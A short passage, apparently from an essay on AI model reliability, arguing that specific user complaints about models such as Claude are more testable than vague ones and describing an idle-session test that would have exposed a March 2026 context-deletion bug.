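Specific complaints are much more useful than general ones. Users are unlikely to imagine Thai characters in an English answer, and the subscriber who found GPT-5.2 in a Codex log had evidence that anyone could inspect. "Claude seems stupid this week" could have nearly any cause, including the user being tired. "Claude forgets what it was doing when I come back from lunch" can be tested by running the same tasks in two sets of sessions, leaving one set idle for more than an hour halfway through, and comparing the results. In late March 2026, that test would have pointed straight to the deletion bug.
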